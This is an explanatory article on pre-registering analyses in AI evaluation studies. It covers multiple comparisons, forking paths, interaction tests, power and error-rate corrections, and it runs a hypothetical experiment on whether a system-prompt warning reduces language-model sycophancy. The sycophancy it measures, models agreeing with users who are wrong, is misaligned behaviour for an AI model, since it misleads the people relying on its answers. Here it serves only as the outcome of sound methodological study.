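# Pre-registering comparisons in AI evaluation studies, and what follows when an effect was not specified in advance

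## What pre-registration is and the problem it answers

Pre-registration means writing a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses into a dated, unalterable record before collecting the data. It comes from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials. Many psychologists adopted it after 2011, and since 2019 a few machine-learning researchers have tried to introduce it to their field. The record lets readers tell which of a paper's results the researchers set out to test and which they found along the way.

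The problem is acute in AI evaluations because they nearly always compare things, such as two models, two prompts, or people with and without an assistant. Even a modest study contains many possible comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance.

### A small study and its vocabulary

Suppose a team wants to know whether a warning makes language models less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. The team gives two models, A and B, the same set of questions, each from a user who states a mistaken opinion and asks what the model thinks. Each model gets every question twice, once with a line warning against flattery in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) and once without that line. Graders mark each answer as sycophantic or not, and the team calculates the share of sycophantic answers.

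The study compares four situations, called conditions: A with the warning, A without it, B with it, and B without it. A comparison, which statisticians also call a contrast, is an estimated difference between conditions, such as A's share without the warning minus A's share with it. Four conditions make six pairs. Two pairs give the effect of the warning, once for each model, and two give the gap between the models, once with the warning and once without. The remaining two compare one model with the warning to the other model without it, so they can't separate the effect of the warning from the gap between the models. The team might also ask whether the warning changes A more than it changes B, which they would measure as a difference of differences, known in statistics as an interaction.

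The share of sycophantic answers is the team's primary outcome, the one measure it will use to judge its main claim. The team could also take many other measures from the same transcripts, such as how often the model corrects the user, how severe the flattery is on a five-point scale, or how often the model apologises. If the team does not name its primary outcome beforehand, it can later pick whichever measure changed.

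The measured shares will differ somewhat even if the warning does nothing, since the questions are only a sample and a model's answers vary from run to run. Researchers use a p-value to judge whether a difference is larger than such noise would easily produce. It is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero and the test's other assumptions held. People often misread it as the probability that the warning is useless. By convention, a result with p below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A team that uses this threshold to test a comparison with no true difference will therefore get a significant result, called a false positive, 5% of the time.

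A 95% confidence interval is a range of possible differences, computed by a method whose ranges contain the true difference in 95% of repeated studies. When the interval excludes zero, the matching test generally gives p below 0.05. The interval is more useful than the p-value alone because it also shows how large or small the effect might plausibly be. But it doesn't protect against selection, since computing forty intervals and reporting only the one that excludes zero is no different from computing forty p-values and reporting only the smallest.

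An analysis is confirmatory if the team fixed the hypothesis, the data and the decision rule before seeing the data. It is exploratory if the team is looking for ideas to test later, with no prior plan for controlling the error rate. Suppose the warning has no visible effect overall, but someone scrolling through the results notices that B flatters less on medical questions, tests that and gets p = 0.02. The p-value would be the same if the team had predicted the medical effect a month earlier, but it would then be much stronger evidence.

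### How false positives add up

A test with a 5% chance of a false positive has a 95% chance of avoiding one. Two independent tests both avoid one with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and k independent tests with probability 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive among k tests is

1 − 0.95^k.

For a set of tests treated as a group, statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate. For the six pairs in the sycophancy study, the formula gives 26%. Suppose the team wrote four system prompts instead of two, ran all four on each of three models, and scored two outcomes. Four prompts make six pairs within each model, so there would be 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 comparisons, not counting comparisons between models. With 36 independent tests and no true differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 84%.

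The tests are not independent. Each prompt condition appears in three of the six pairs, so if one condition happened by chance to draw an unusual number of sycophantic answers, all three differences would shift together. The 84% figure is therefore approximate. The expected number of false positives is still 36 × 0.05 = 1.8, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. For example, if all 36 tests always gave the same result, an average of 19 in every 20 studies would contain no false positives and one would contain 36, which is still 1.8 per study.

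A bigger benchmark doesn't reduce the number of false positives. At a significance threshold of 0.05, 5% of comparisons with no real difference will come out significant, whether the benchmark has a hundred questions or a hundred thousand. The accidental differences that reach significance are smaller when there are more questions, so a large study gives some protection to a reader who checks the effect size as well as the p-value.

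If the team reports all 36 results, readers can take that number into account. A paper that reports only one result is harder to judge, because nobody outside the team, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how many others there might have been.

### The 2011 simulations

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, quantified this harder case. They used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices researchers make in running and analysing a study, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. None of these choices is dishonest. Often no option is clearly right, and a researcher who hopes for a result will tend to find the option that produces it the most reasonable.

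They simulated experiments in which no effect existed. The basic design had two conditions with 20 observations each, all drawn from the same normal distribution. They ran a set of analyses that a researcher might plausibly try on each of 15,000 simulated samples, and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| What the simulated researcher was free to do | False positives at p < 0.05 | False positives at p < 0.01 |
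|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per condition and test again | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Choose the outcome and add observations | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Choose the outcome, add observations and use gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
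| All four freedoms together | 60.7% | 21.5% |

The row on three conditions comes closest to an evaluation that runs several models or prompts. There the simulated researcher tested each of the three pairs and also a straight-line trend across all of them. These four tests gave a false-positive rate of 12.6%, slightly below the 14.3% that three independent tests would have given. The rate is lower because the pairs share data and the trend test nearly repeats the comparison of the lowest condition with the highest. The right-hand column shows that a researcher with all four freedoms still gets a false positive in about one study out of five at the much stricter threshold of 0.01.

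Checking the results too often considerably raises the false positive rate by itself. If a researcher starts with 10 observations per condition, tests after every further observation, and stops at significance or at 50 observations, the false positive rate is 22%.

The famous 60.7% is the chance of a false positive when a researcher uses all four freedoms to study an effect that does not exist and counts any significant result as a success. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, which also depends on how many of the effects people study are real and how many researchers work this way. Simmons and colleagues thought their rates might be too low, if anything, because they had left out other common freedoms, such as excluding participants or choosing among more than two measures.

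"False-Positive Psychology" reports a real experiment in which listening to a song appeared to make people younger. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece and then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with p = 0.040. This account is true, but it leaves out that 34 students took part and that some of them heard a third song. The researchers also asked a dozen questions but mentioned only two, and they looked at the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

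The paper proposed disclosure rather than pre-registration. It said researchers should list every measure and condition, and report how a result changes without its exclusions and adjustments. They had to set only the rule for ending data collection in advance. The paper rejected using a stricter significance threshold to match the number of tests, because nobody can tell how many flexible choices went into a given finding.

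### One test can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be invalid even when researchers ran only one analysis, the sensible one, and reported it, as many can honestly say they did.

In Gelman and Loken's notation, y is the data and φ is all the choices that turn data into a test: which observations to drop, how to code them, and which comparison to make. A researcher who settles φ in advance computes the test T(y; φ). A researcher who goes fishing computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken describe a procedure between these two, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs only one test but chooses it based on the data, and would have chosen another had the data come out differently. They think most researchers who know they did not go fishing followed this third procedure, though such researchers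 tend to conclude that they must have settled φ in advance.

A test that nobody ran can matter because a p-value depends on datasets that never occurred. It is the share of those datasets in which, if there were no effect, the researcher's procedure would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. That procedure includes how the researcher chooses the test.

The sycophancy study shows how natural this can feel. The team expects the warning to work. It sees a clear drop in sycophancy in model A and little in B, and reasons that A follows instructions more closely, so the effect could be expected to show there. It tests A and finds p = 0.03. Had the drop appeared in B, the team would have reasoned that B was more sycophantic to begin with and had more room to improve. Both explanations are sensible, and either way the team runs only one test. Yet a team that looks at two unrelated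 differences and tests the larger one will get a false positive whenever either is large enough, which happens just under 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²). That is nearly twice the nominal 5% rate with only two possible comparisons, and a real study has far more.

Gelman and Loken illustrate the point with two papers published in *Psychological Science* in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, than on all other days. They found this effect across all the women in their samples. Durante and colleagues, studying how women intended to vote, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the rest, and reported an effect that ran in opposite directions for single and partnered women. Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis suggested by earlier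 research. Gelman and Loken believed them but held that this made no difference, because a single scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory.

Gelman and Loken admit that the argument is awkward because it faults a paper for what its authors would have done with different data, which nobody can observe. The evidence is circumstantial, chiefly that researchers on neighbouring topics made different choices and each found significant results. When a researcher insists that no other analysis was ever under consideration, Gelman and Loken ask why the researcher did not register the analysis. They have more sympathy for a researcher who says that a paper ought to report what turned up. That position is respectable, but a researcher who takes it can no longer rely on the claim that chance would produce such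 a result less than one time in twenty.

The problem that pre-registration addresses is mild when true effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise, because a poor analysis choice then seldom produces a false finding. Some AI evaluations meet these conditions. If one model solves most of a set of problems and another solves almost none, nearly any analysis will show the difference, but whether a gap of a few percentage points between prompts appears will depend on the analysis chosen.

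### What a registration settles

In the notation above, a pre-registration fixes φ before y exists. The researchers commit to particular tests, and the 5% false-positive rate holds for those tests. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features of the practice: researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan where others can find it, and report every analysis they planned. People tend to forget the reporting. If a team registers six comparisons and publishes only the one that worked, it is no better off than if it had registered none.

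*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reproduces the questions from a common short form on the website AsPredicted. Researchers state whether they have collected any data yet, their hypothesis, the key outcome and how they will measure it, the conditions, exactly which analyses they will run, how they will handle outliers and exclusions, and how many observations they will collect. The sycophancy team would have to state, among other things, whether its main claim concerns the warning's effect in A, in B, in both together or the difference between the effects in A and B, and how it will treat answers in which the model refuses to reply.

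How much detail a plan needs depends on its purpose. In a blog post written after the forking-paths paper, Gelman separated two purposes that people confuse. A one-line public announcement that a study is under way is enough to address the worry that researchers hide failed studies, but addressing multiple comparisons requires a full specification, including the rules for excluding data. "We will test whether warnings reduce sycophancy" would serve the first purpose but leave the analysis choices open. Gelman also argued that registration cannot fix a badly designed study. When measurements are noisy and the effect is tiny, a significant result will greatly overestimate the effect and may well have the wrong sign, even if the study was registered.

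In a registered report, researchers send their plan to a journal, reviewers criticise it, and the journal provisionally accepts the paper before anyone knows the results. In an ordinary registration, researchers deposit their plan with a registry and proceed, with no review and no promise of publication. A journal that has already accepted the plan cannot reject the paper because the results are negative. Reviewers can also catch flaws in the plan while there is still time to fix them. An argument for one kind of registration may fail for the other, but writers do not always distinguish the two, as Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) point out in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*.

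Machine-learning researchers already have a safeguard, the held-out test set, so it is fair to ask why they should need pre-registration as well. In the method that *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes, researchers divide the data into three parts. They fit candidate models on a training set, choose among them on a validation set, and score the chosen model once on a test set they have not yet used. A model that has merely memorised noise will do badly on the test set.

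Keeping the test set untouched until the end guards against one kind of self-deception, but researchers can still choose what to predict, how to filter the data, which metric to report and which rival methods to beat. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how far social-media posts spread. With the same data and model specification, a researcher who predicts whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts can report an accuracy close to 100%, while one who predicts the number of re-posts explains about 35% of the variation. The first result makes the model look better than it is, because so few posts reach 10 re-posts that "no" is nearly always the right answer. A researcher could try both versions during training, leave the test set untouched until the end, and still publish only the more impressive result. Hofman and colleagues therefore propose registering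 twice, first before training, to specify the problem and how success will be measured, and again before using the test set.

A study like the one on sycophancy has no such safeguard, because nobody is training a model and the questions are the whole experiment. Vaccaro (2026) writes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that there is no test set to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation".

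### A limit on claims, not on analyses

A team that registers its plan may still run any analysis it likes, though the most common fear about registration is that it would forbid discovery. Gelman says that many of his most important applied results were interactions that he and his colleagues noticed only after spending a long time with their data, and that a full plan would have been impossible for this kind of work. The sycophancy team can still split its results by topic, read the transcripts and investigate the odd result in the medical questions, but it can't present that result as a test that the hypothesis passed. Simmons and colleagues had already recommended in 2011 that researchers explore freely and either report the work as exploration or follow it with an exact replication.

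The reason is more a matter of logic than of good manners. Presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as though it had come first is called HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known". *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* calls this circular because the same data that suggest the hypothesis are then used to "test" it. The medical effect was almost certain to pass a test on the same answers in which the team had first noticed it.

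Some methodologists think that advocates of pre-registration claim too much. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that registration neither secures statistical rigour nor is necessary for it. A plan can commit researchers to a faulty test, and departing from the plan can correct the fault. An unregistered analysis may also be valid. These points are correct, and they are good reasons not to treat "pre-registered" as a mark of quality. A dated plan is still useful, because the error rate of a test depends on how the researchers came to choose it. Outsiders cannot see that from the finished paper, and the plan is the most direct evidence of it they are likely to get.

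### From trial registries to AI agents

Medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s to help one another recruit patients. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology, introduced a practice at the new *European Journal of Parapsychology* under which experimenters stated their problem, hypotheses and design before starting. Søgaard and colleagues take this as the start of pre-registration in today's sense.

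In medicine, the pressure to register studies arose because drug companies published their favourable trials and left others unpublished. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and in 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. According to Vaccaro, the registry now holds more than half a million entries. However, an entry need not contain a full analysis plan, so registration does more to reveal hidden studies than to limit forking paths.

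Parapsychology again played a part when psychology took up pre-registration. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) date their field's reform to 2010–2012 and begin their account with Daryl Bem, whose nine experiments on extrasensory perception appeared in social psychology's most prestigious journal in 2011. Using accepted methods, Bem found that students could predict the position of erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Readers had to accept either that precognition was real or that the methods were faulty. *False-Positive Psychology* came out the same year. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated a set of published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions, and the repetitions found effects about half as large. By then researchers could register a study by filling in a form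 on a free website. One such site, OSF Registries, now holds over 100,000 public registrations. Early evidence on whether registration has made findings more reliable is encouraging.

Pre-registration was rare in research on language technology. When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive for their 2021 proposal, they found four papers that mentioned it, two of them for a study of their own. They drew up questions for researchers to answer when pre-registering different kinds of work. An experimenter would state the hypotheses, the parameter settings, the data and how they would split the data into training and test sets. Someone planning to study a system's mistakes would state which mistakes they expected, how they would sample the outputs and how many people would judge them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also urged journals to offer registered reports, and knew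 of none in the field that did.

Søgaard and colleagues replied two years later with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, which includes an objection that applies to much AI research. A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, just before the first patient enters, but in language research the data usually exist already and everyone has worked with them. Requiring registration before the data exist would therefore exclude most papers in the field. The philosopher who defends registration welcomes this as a reason to build new test sets. That answer is easier to accept for evaluations in which the data are a model's new responses, since those do not exist until somebody runs the model.

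A few machine-learning researchers had tried registered reports. Workshops on pre-registration took place at a computer-vision conference in 2019 and at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in 2020 and 2021. At both NeurIPS workshops, according to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), reviewers assessed experimental protocols before any results existed. The practice did not spread. In early 2023, Søgaard and colleagues saw no publications yet from the 2019 and 2021 workshops, and no change in how people worked.

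Vaccaro's 2026 ICML position paper reopened the case for pre-registration in a newer kind of study, in which researchers put language models through behavioural experiments like those psychologists run on people. It catalogues the choices that such experiments add and offers a template for registering them. It also answers an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who asked in 2023 what registration could be worth when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the expense of recruiting and paying human participants used to discourage researchers from trying a hundred versions of a study, and that without it something else has to restrain them. These experiments are also cheap to repeat, but repeating them may not expose false findings, because rerunning the published prompt on the published model will usually reproduce the published answer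 without revealing which prompts and models the researchers tried first and dropped.

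## Writing the comparison between conditions into the plan

Suppose the sycophancy team registers this sentence: "We will compare conditions to see whether the warning affects sycophancy, using appropriate statistical tests." The team could still count a rise in sycophancy as an effect and choose the test after seeing the data. A better entry would let someone outside the team run the analysis and reach the same conclusion using only the plan and the data file.

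### An entry that a stranger could run

The team first decides what quantity it wants to estimate. Besides choosing between A, B and their average, it has to say whether it will measure the fall in sycophantic answers in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting level, because the scale can change the conclusion. If one model's rate of sycophantic answers falls from 30% to 20% and another's from 6% to 3%, the first has fallen further in percentage points, but the second has fallen by a larger proportion, a half rather than a third. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, measures effects in odds, and the second model's fall is larger on that scale too. In 2017 Uri Simonsohn discussed a much-cited version of this problem on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. He explained that an interaction in such a regression need not have the same sign as its effect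 on the outcome.

Next the team names the two conditions, attaches the exact wording of both system prompts, and says which share it will subtract from which. It then states whether it expects the difference to be positive or negative. Predicting the direction permits a one-sided test, which counts only results in that direction and so halves the p-value when the prediction is right. The team has to choose the test and its direction beforehand, because picking the side after seeing the result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. It must also accept that a large effect in the opposite direction will count as a failure.

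The test has to suit the design. If every run used a fresh question, the team could divide the difference between the two shares by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one repetition of the study to the next. With n runs in each condition, a share p₀ without the warning and a share p₁ with it,

z = (p₀ − p₁) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n],

and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction gives p below 0.05. When the same questions appear in both conditions, the team should compare the answers question by question instead.

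A decision rule specifies which results would support which claims. Vaccaro asks researchers to register a significance threshold, a minimum effect size or both. The rule should also cover non-significant results, since they are not evidence that the difference is zero. To claim "no meaningful effect", a team has to name in advance the smallest change it would care about, say 3 points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie between −3 and 3.

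After that the team lists the family of tests, meaning all the tests that could lead it to announce a success. Last come the sample size and the stopping rule. Researchers usually choose a sample size for its power, the chance of getting a significant result if the true effect has some assumed size. For 80% power the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which puts it 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold. Setting z to 2.8 in the formula above and solving for n gives

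n = 2.8² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The team needs about 290 runs with the warning and 290 without it to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. If its main claim concerns the average over two models, each model can supply half of the runs in each condition. The stopping rule specifies when data collection ends and whether anyone will look at the results before then. Vaccaro allows staged plans as long as the researchers write the rules for each stage in advance, such as switching to harder items if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

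| Decision | Vague entry | Entry a stranger could run |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The effect of the warning | Share of sycophantic answers without the warning minus the share with it, in percentage points, averaged equally over models A and B |
| Conditions | With and without a warning | The two attached system prompts, which differ by one line |
| Direction | The warning affects sycophancy | The share is lower with the warning; two-sided test |
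| Test | Appropriate statistical tests | For each question, the fall averaged over A and B; then the mean of these falls divided by its standard error |
| Decision rule | We will look for significant effects | If p < 0.05 and the share falls, we claim that the warning reduces sycophancy on average in these models; otherwise we report the estimate and interval and make no such claim |
| Family | We will compare conditions | Two tests in this order: the average fall, then A's fall minus B's. We run the second only if the first succeeds. Everything else is exploratory |
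| Sample and stopping | About 200 runs | 200 questions, each asked once in all four conditions; nobody analyses results until all 800 answers are in |

### Registering two effects and claiming a difference

Even careful plans often omit this comparison. Suppose the team had registered two hypotheses, that the warning reduces sycophancy in A and that it reduces sycophancy in B, and then ran both tests exactly as registered. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every run uses a fresh question, with 200 runs in each of the four conditions.

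| | Without warning | With warning | Fall (points) | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 20% | 10 | 4.30 | 2.32 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 28% | 24% | 4 | 4.38 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| A's fall minus B's | | | 6 | 6.1 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The team writes that the warning works in A but not in B. This sounds like a summary of the first two rows, but it is a claim about the third, which the team neither registered nor tested. The difference of differences is

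(30 − 20) − (28 − 24) = 6 points.

The two falls come from separate runs, so their squared standard errors add, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.30² + 4.38²) = 6.1 points. That gives p = 0.33 and a 95% interval from −6 to 18 points. The warning may work much better in A, equally well in both, or somewhat better in B.

The half of the sentence about B is also unsupported, because the interval for B's fall runs from about −5 to 13 points and so includes the 10-point fall that the team measured in A. The data do support a claim about both models together, since the average fall is 7 points with a standard error of 3.1 (p = 0.02).

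One test is often significant when the other is not, even if the two effects are identical. If the warning worked equally well in both models and each test had 80% power, this would happen in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of studies. With 50% power, it would happen in half of them.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described the mistake in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second is far from significant. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14, so chance could easily produce it.

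Comparing p-values can mislead even when they are far apart. Gelman argues in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that people greatly understate the problem when they treat it as one of borderline cases. A p-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence and one of 0.2 looks like none, yet they correspond to z-scores of 2.8 and 1.3. If they came from two identical experiments, the results would differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

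The mistake gets past expert reviewers. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the authors had reason to compare two effects. In 78, the authors tested the difference, and in 79 they compared significance levels instead at least once. Among another 120 articles, on cellular and molecular neuroscience, at least 25 contained the error and none used the correct procedure.

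Not all of these papers reached a wrong conclusion. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the faulty cases, often because one effect was so much larger than the other. They could not tell in the remaining two thirds. They also suspected that some researchers compare significance levels because they ran the proper test and its result was not significant.

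In one variety they describe, a researcher finds that damage to one brain region significantly impairs memory, finds no significant effect for two neighbouring regions, and concludes that memory depends specifically on the first. An evaluator reasons the same way when they get one significant result among several topics and write that a model flatters users "only on medical questions". This mistake can't arise in many AI papers because they report no statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any.

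*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) illustrates why a study should compare its conditions directly. In two pre-registered experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their minds on a political question. Some of them first read a general warning that such models can be prompted to persuade. In the second experiment, another group read the warning and also learned which way the model would argue. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points on a 100-point scale (p = 0.053), and the more specific one reduced it by 3.50 points (p = 0.046). Only the second result falls below the 0.05 threshold, but this does not show that a warning has to disclose the model's aim in order to work. When Orchinik and Rand tested the two warnings against each other, they found no significant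 difference (p = 0.86).

If the paper might say that an effect is larger in one model, topic or group than in another, the team should register that difference as a separate hypothesis, with a direction and a test. This adds one line to the plan. If the team does not care about the difference, it can report both effects with their intervals and leave out words such as "only" and "but not".

### Why the difference needs more data

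Adding the line is easier than collecting enough data to test it. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the standard derivation. Take N runs in all, split equally among the four conditions, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single run's outcome. The main effect, which here means the warning's effect averaged over both models, compares one half of the runs with the other half. Its standard error is

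√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

The difference of differences combines four averages, each from a quarter of the runs, so its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large.

Power depends on the size of the effect divided by its standard error. If the difference of differences is as large as the main effect, the team has to halve its standard error to get the same power. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes 2² = 4 times as many runs. If the difference of differences is only half as large as the main effect, its standard error has to fall to a quarter, which takes 4² = 16 times as many runs.

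How often each case arises depends on how the effect varies between models. Suppose the warning reduces sycophancy by 10 points on average.

| Fall in A | Fall in B | Difference | Runs needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 16 times |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 4 times |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | the same |

Gelman regards the top row as a sensible default, since "main effect" suggests something fairly stable. Readers of his blog objected that an interaction need not be half the size of a main effect, and in a follow-up (2023) he agrees that the factor of 16 comes from an assumption about the subject under study. If an effect vanishes in one group, no extra data are needed. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, distinguish twelve types of interaction, because the size to expect depends on the interaction's shape. For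 a plan, this means writing down the four expected shares and calculating the sample size from them. The sycophancy team had 200 runs in each condition. If it had expected exactly the shares it found, it would have needed about 1,640 in each to have 80% power to detect the 6-point difference.

Many studies find an effect in one model, then add a second model to show that the effect is absent there. Simonsohn worked through this design on Data Colada. If the original two conditions had 80% power, and the follow-up uses the same number of observations in each of four conditions, the power to detect the difference between the two effects is only 51%, even when the effect disappears completely in the second setting. That difference is then as large as the original effect, but its standard error is √2 times larger, so the expected z falls from 2.8 to 2.0, about the threshold for significance.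 If the effect shrinks by 70%, the follow-up needs four times as many observations per condition, so an original study with 100 participants would need a follow-up with 800.

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In Gelman's main example, a study with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for an interaction half that size. When such a study finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value, because only a large overestimate can reach significance. Gelman therefore criticises designing a study around its main effect, "maybe even preregistering", and then looking for whatever turns up in the interactions.

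The persuasion study shows that a plan can include an interaction without the study having the data to support a claim about it. In the first experiment the model used either factual or emotional appeals, and the registered regression included an interaction between the warning and the type of appeal. The second included interactions between each warning and the participant's earlier attitude. In their main results, Orchinik and Rand report the warning's average effect, a reduction of 1.81 points in the first experiment, with a standard error of about 0.55. If roughly half the participants saw each type of appeal, the standard error for the interaction would be about twice that. With 1,992 participants, the experiment would then have had 80% power only if the warning's effect differed between the two types of appeal by at least about 3 points, which is more than its whole average effect.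 The experiment had enough data to show that the warning helps, but it was poorly suited to showing which type of appeal the warning helps more against.

Reporting the average also avoids the common mistake of reading the warning's effect against one type of appeal as its average effect. If a researcher codes factual appeals as 0 and emotional ones as 1 and includes the interaction, the coefficient labelled "warning" is the warning's effect against factual appeals alone. Coding the two types as −0.5 and 0.5 makes it the average effect when the groups are equal in size. Gelman simulated 1,000 observations both ways. The standard error of the "main effect" was 0.63 with the centred coding and 0.89 with zeros and ones, while the interaction's standard error was 1.26 with both. Researchers who name a regression in their plan should therefore also specify how they will code each variable and which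 coefficient, or combination of coefficients, answers the question.

### Several tests in one plan

When a plan contains several tests, the team has to decide how to handle the familywise error rate, and that decision depends on how the tests combine into a claim.

If the team would announce a finding after success on any one of several tests, it needs to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by that number. With four tests and a threshold of 0.05, each p-value has to be at or below 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The chance of at least one false positive then can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05, however the tests depend on one another.

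Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. Suppose the team tests the warning in four models and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05/1, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold. The first p-value is below 0.0125, but the second isn't below 0.0167, so only the first result is significant. The third p-value is never compared with its threshold, although 0.030 would have been significant in a study with a single test. If the second p-value had been 0.015, it would have been significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's.

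In fixed-sequence testing, the team ranks its hypotheses before collecting data and tests each at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. This keeps the familywise error rate at 5% because the team can make a false claim only if it gets a false positive on the first untrue hypothesis in the list. If the team had ranked the four models in the order of the p-values above, three of the four results would have passed, but if it had put the model with p = 0.20 first, none would have. The method therefore works best when the team knows in advance which comparison matters most and is likely to succeed. If the team chooses the order after seeing the results, the method no longer controls the error rate.

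Bonferroni's correction is unnecessarily strict when test results are correlated, as they are when all conditions share the same questions. Arawjo therefore recommends two other methods for small AI evaluations. Shaffer's method uses the logical constraints among comparisons. With three models, if two pairs are equal, the third must be too. So once the researcher has established one difference, at most one of the remaining pairs can be equal, and the threshold for both rises to 0.05. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the data to estimate how correlated the tests are, and Arawjo advises using it only with at least 30 items. Testing every pair is still unwise with either method. A grid of eight models and five prompts has 40 combinations and 780 pairs, for which Bonferroni's threshold would be 0.00006. A team gains far more power by registering only the four pairs it cares about than by using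 a better correction.

No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary when the claim requires every test to succeed. If the team will claim success only when the warning works in all nine models tested, each test can use the full 0.05 threshold. In the worst case, the warning works in eight models but not the ninth, and the team makes a false claim only if the ninth test gives a false positive, which happens 5% of the time. If success in any one model were enough, nine independent tests of a useless warning would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. However, requiring every test to succeed reduces power. With 80% power for each test, nine independent tests would all succeed only 13% of the time, so each needs about 98% power to give the whole set an 80% chance.

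Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, registered a rule of this strict kind. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object they have no name for yet, a bias called mutual exclusivity. Cacioli asked whether small language models trained on transcripts of adults talking to children acquire a similar bias. The prompts mentioned two familiar objects, such as a ball and a cup, then named one of them again and left a final noun blank. Mutual exclusivity predicts that naming the ball again makes "ball" less likely in the blank. A pilot had suggested that repetition makes it more likely, and Cacioli registered this as the first hypothesis before training the main set of 45 models. These covered three sizes and three lengths of training, with five models in each of the nine cells. The hypothesis would succeed only if, in every cell, a one-sided test showed at the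 0.05 level that repetition raised the noun's probability in more than half of the cases. All nine cells passed, with repetition raising the probability in 85 to 100 percent of cases.

One of Cacioli's other hypotheses shows what can go wrong in such a plan. It predicted that the effect would grow with every further repetition in more than half of the cases, again in all nine cells. Eight cells passed, and in the ninth the count was 12 out of 25. Cacioli calls the hypothesis "partially confirmed", but it failed under the plan's rule, which required all nine cells to pass and had no partial category. The entry also named a test for an upward trend, which was significant in all nine cells. The test and the criterion for success gave different results because a trend can rise overall without rising at every step.

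Another hypothesis used a one-sided test on only five pairs of results per cell, one for each model. The smallest p-value this test can give is 1/2⁵ = 0.031, when all five pairs differ in the predicted direction. They did in every cell, and the hypothesis passed. A two-sided test could never have reached 0.05, and the one-sided test could not have passed after a Bonferroni correction for even two tests. A team can find this out before registering by calculating the p-value for the best possible result.

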